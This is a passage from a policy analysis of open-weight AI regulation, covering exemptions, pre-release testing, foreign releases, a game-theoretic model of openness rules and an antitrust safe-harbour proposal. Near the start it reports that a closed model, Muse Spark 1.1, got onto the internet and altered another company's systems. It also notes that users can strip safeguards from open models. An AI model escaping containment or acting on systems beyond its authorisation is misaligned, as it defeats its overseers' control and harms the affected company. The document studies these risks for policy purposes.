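Mark MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, makes a case similar to Harris's in Tech Policy Press. He opposes a general ban on open models but thinks that publishing weights is a business decision that should not excuse a developer from reducing risks. His example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to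 exempt the newer model from the tests just because people will be able to download it.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants capable models tested, whether open or closed. He has denied ever advocating a ban on open weights, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*.

Testing an open model with its safeguards removed would answer the common objection that testing is pointless because users can remove them. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can also get round the safeguards of closed models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss, it deliberately fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. No outsider supervised the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability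 without presenting comparable tests, so in this case the voluntary approach put the burden of testing on the more careful company.

The argument against exemptions works well for testing, which any developer can do before release, but less well for duties that require continuing control, such as shutting down every copy of a model. The same duties can also be harder for small developers to meet. A company that has spent $100 million on training can pay for a month of tests, but a university department may not be able to.

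### Releases from other countries

The strongest open models are Chinese, so a domestic rule may not reach the models that worry its supporters most. Lambert argues that if the United States banned a model that China allowed, a bad actor could still get it very easily, while American businesses would lose access. He thinks only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models.

Gomes argues that restrictions push people towards unsupervised channels. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% said they suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Neither example involves model weights, but a file is easier to smuggle than a chip, so people would probably evade a ban on weights at least as much. Gomes thinks subsidised access to a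 monitored service would keep more people where their activity can be audited.

MacCarthy accepts that some people would evade a ban but thinks it could still do some good. Most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run models on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. He compares the objection that people would evade a ban to the claim that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and says that gun bans have still made many countries safer. The comparison is imperfect, since people can copy weights endlessly and a foreign criminal can use them to attack American computers from abroad. A ban would therefore do more to stop casual misuse than a determined attack.

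Like Lambert, MacCarthy wants international cooperation, but he would not wait for it. He would require every model, foreign or domestic, to meet safety rules before entering the American market, and would use that requirement as leverage in talks with China. It would affect companies that want American customers more than those content to give their models away elsewhere.

The foreign-release objection is strongest when an equally capable foreign model is already available, because restricting a domestic one achieves little. It is weaker when a domestic company is about to publish the most capable open model in the world, because withholding it could delay everyone's access to a model that capable. A rule could account for this difference by comparing each model with the best one already available for download. But it would also need a fixed upper limit, or each foreign release would justify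 a slightly more dangerous domestic one.

### How developers might respond to narrower relief

If narrowing an exemption led developers to keep their models closed, the public would lose the benefits of openness. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) represents this choice as a game between two companies.

A "generalist" has a general-purpose model with baseline performance α₀ and chooses how open to make it. Openness, ω, ranges from near 0 for a closed model to 1 for one with everything public and no restrictions on use. A "specialist" then fine-tunes the model to performance α₁. Their joint revenue equals α₁, and they bargain over the generalist's share, δ. The regulator sets θ, the minimum openness that counts as open source, and p, the cost to the generalist if its model falls short. In the EU, p would be the cost of the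 paperwork that open developers are exempt from.

The companies' payoffs are:

- generalist: [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω), minus p if ω < θ;
- specialist: [1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω.

Here ε is the benefit to the generalist's reputation from openness, and c is the cost of running the model. A generalist that opens its model loses direct revenue and has to document and release the model, but shifts running costs to others. The specialist can improve an open model more cheaply. If the specialist takes part, its best choice is α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω]/2.

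Qiu and colleagues find that the effect of regulation depends on the model's baseline performance. When it is low, a suitable threshold and penalty can lead the generalist to open a model it would have kept closed, and both companies gain. When it is high, regulation can at most move gains from the generalist to the specialist. If the threshold is too demanding for the penalty, the generalist keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, which leaves both companies worse off. If the threshold and penalty are both very high, the generalist withdraws the model.

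A numerical example shows how large the relief must be. Suppose the companies split revenue equally, ε is 0.15, c is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.2. The payoffs imply that the generalist will open its model only if avoiding p saves it at least the following share of the revenue from a closed model:

| Baseline performance | Saving needed, as a share of closed revenue |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% |
| 1 | 24% |
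| 5 | 26% |

The EU's exemption from paperwork is very unlikely to be worth a quarter of a leading model's revenue. If the game is roughly right, companies that publish highly capable models do so for other reasons, and few would stop if the exemption were removed. The exemption could matter more for weaker models, which are also the least dangerous.

The game cannot show whether narrowing an exemption would be good policy, because Qiu and colleagues assume that openness and performance are generally beneficial and leave out safety risks. They also leave out competition between generalists, though a company may publish weights mainly to take customers from a rival. The example uses illustrative numbers and a fixed revenue split, whereas in the full model the split changes with regulation.

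### Ways to write the relief

Seven drafting choices affect how easily legislators or officials can narrow relief later. A law could combine several of them.

| Choice | Effect on entrenchment | Cost to small developers | Who measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief ends at a measured capability | Low, because no new vote is needed for each model | Low if a cheap test clears most models | Developer, with checks by a government institute or outside assessor |
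| Expiry date | Low, because supporters must win a vote to keep the relief | Uncertainty before each expiry | Nobody, unless the law requires a study |
| Scheduled review | Slightly lower, because the question returns but inaction keeps the relief | Time spent on consultations | The agency that conducts the review |
| Delegated power to adjust | Low if officials can tighten as well as loosen | Uncertainty, which limits and notice periods can reduce | The agency |
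| Control-based duty | Little to withdraw, because the law has no open-source exemption | Usually low | Nobody measures capability, but courts may decide who had control |
| Testing before release | No direct effect, but it provides evidence for narrowing | High if it covers every model | Developer, government or outside assessor |
| Delayed release | Gives officials more time to narrow the relief | Lost time against competitors | Whoever decides which models must wait |

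Ending an exemption when a model reaches a set level of measured capability addresses the timing problem most directly, because the rule is already in place when the model reaches that level. Some open developers may accept the idea. According to press coverage that Lambert quotes, a representative of Reflection AI, an American open-model company, argued at a White House meeting that open models should get exemptions based on their capabilities. Özcan and colleagues would allow open release only if the developer provides credible evidence that it can mitigate the risks. That would protect against unknown dangers, but small developers may not be able to produce such evidence.

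Deciding which models to test is difficult because nobody knows which ones are dangerous until someone tests them. NTIA recommended that the government set criteria for which models need testing before their weights become widely available. A short screening test could be one criterion, and only models with high scores would need expert evaluation. A developer could run 100 simulated network attacks for about $120 in computing costs, at the $1.19 per attempt that AISI reported for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Staff time would cost much more, so a public body would need to provide the test ready to use.

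Testing also requires enough evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for mandatory pre-release tests by CAISI. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and developers could release their models if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute concluded that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. It also suggested that, with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. That may be less true for open models, which come from more developers, many of them abroad.

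An exemption with an expiry date ends unless legislators renew it. If a renewal bill had a 70% chance of passing each of four veto points, as in the earlier example, it would fail about three times in four, so legislators could end useful relief by accident. They can make expiry less disruptive by applying it only to new models, so that people who already rely on a published model keep their current terms. Scheduled reviews avoid accidental expiry, but legislators can ignore them.

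Officials with delegated power can act faster, but they can narrow an exemption only if they are allowed to tighten the rules as well as loosen them, as the Commission is. A legislature could reassure developers by setting upper and lower limits and requiring three months' notice of any change. That notice period would take up most of a four-month lag, so the law would also need an emergency procedure for individual models.

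Duties based on control burden small developers less because they require only what a developer can do. Slater gives the example of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which largely excludes free software supplied outside commercial activity and has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards". But these duties end when the developer's control ends, so they cannot replace testing before release.

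Delaying release gives defenders and officials more time. If open models are four months behind, making developers wait another three before publishing weights extends that time to seven months. But the gain could disappear if a foreign rival outside the law's reach published first. *Position* (2025) proposes a related compromise, requiring leading companies to publish much smaller "analog" versions of their models after a set delay. Researchers could study these without getting the most capable weights.

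The EU might workably keep the exemption from writing documentation for other companies but require developers to send regulators the results of a screening test run with safeguards removed. A score above a published limit would end the exemption for that model and trigger expert tests before release. The Commission could move the limit within a range set by law. A dishonest developer could still submit results from a weaker version of the model, but officials could repeat the test once the weights were public and fine the developer if it had assets they could reach.

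### Trading antitrust relief for open releases

In October 2026 Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer proposed making open releases a condition of a different kind of legal relief, an antitrust safe harbour. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, leading American companies want this protection from liability when they cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, companies that used the safe harbour would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation.

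The aim is to give developers an American alternative they can plan around. Chinese open models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American ones for 36.5%. American companies publish models irregularly and often on stricter terms. Among models with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of Chinese releases used the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, compared with 29% of American releases.

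A published model would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models and safe enough to release, without helping rivals so much that it threatens the company's intellectual property. The paper says such models exist but concedes that the range is narrow. The lower end of that range rises whenever a Chinese company publishes a better model, but the level at which a model becomes dangerous does not. If the lower end reaches that level, an independent evaluator would have to reject releases that the schedule requires. The company should then be able to miss a release without losing the safe harbour. Otherwise, it would have a reason to press for a favourable evaluation.

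The trade also depends on companies needing the safe harbour. Just Security reports that in-house lawyers consider the law too unclear to let researchers contact competitors directly about security. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former antitrust officials doubt that a special exemption is necessary. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The Justice Department has reportedly considered updating its guidance, and in 2014 it and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. If companies can get similar assurance about AI through guidance, they have little reason to publish valuable models in exchange for a statutory safe harbour.

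The arrangement might be harder to withdraw than an ordinary exemption, because the companies would defend their protection from antitrust law and the businesses using their models would defend the release schedule. Congress could reduce this risk by giving the safe harbour an expiry date and letting the evaluator stop any release, though a schedule that officials could interrupt would be less useful to the businesses it is meant to attract.
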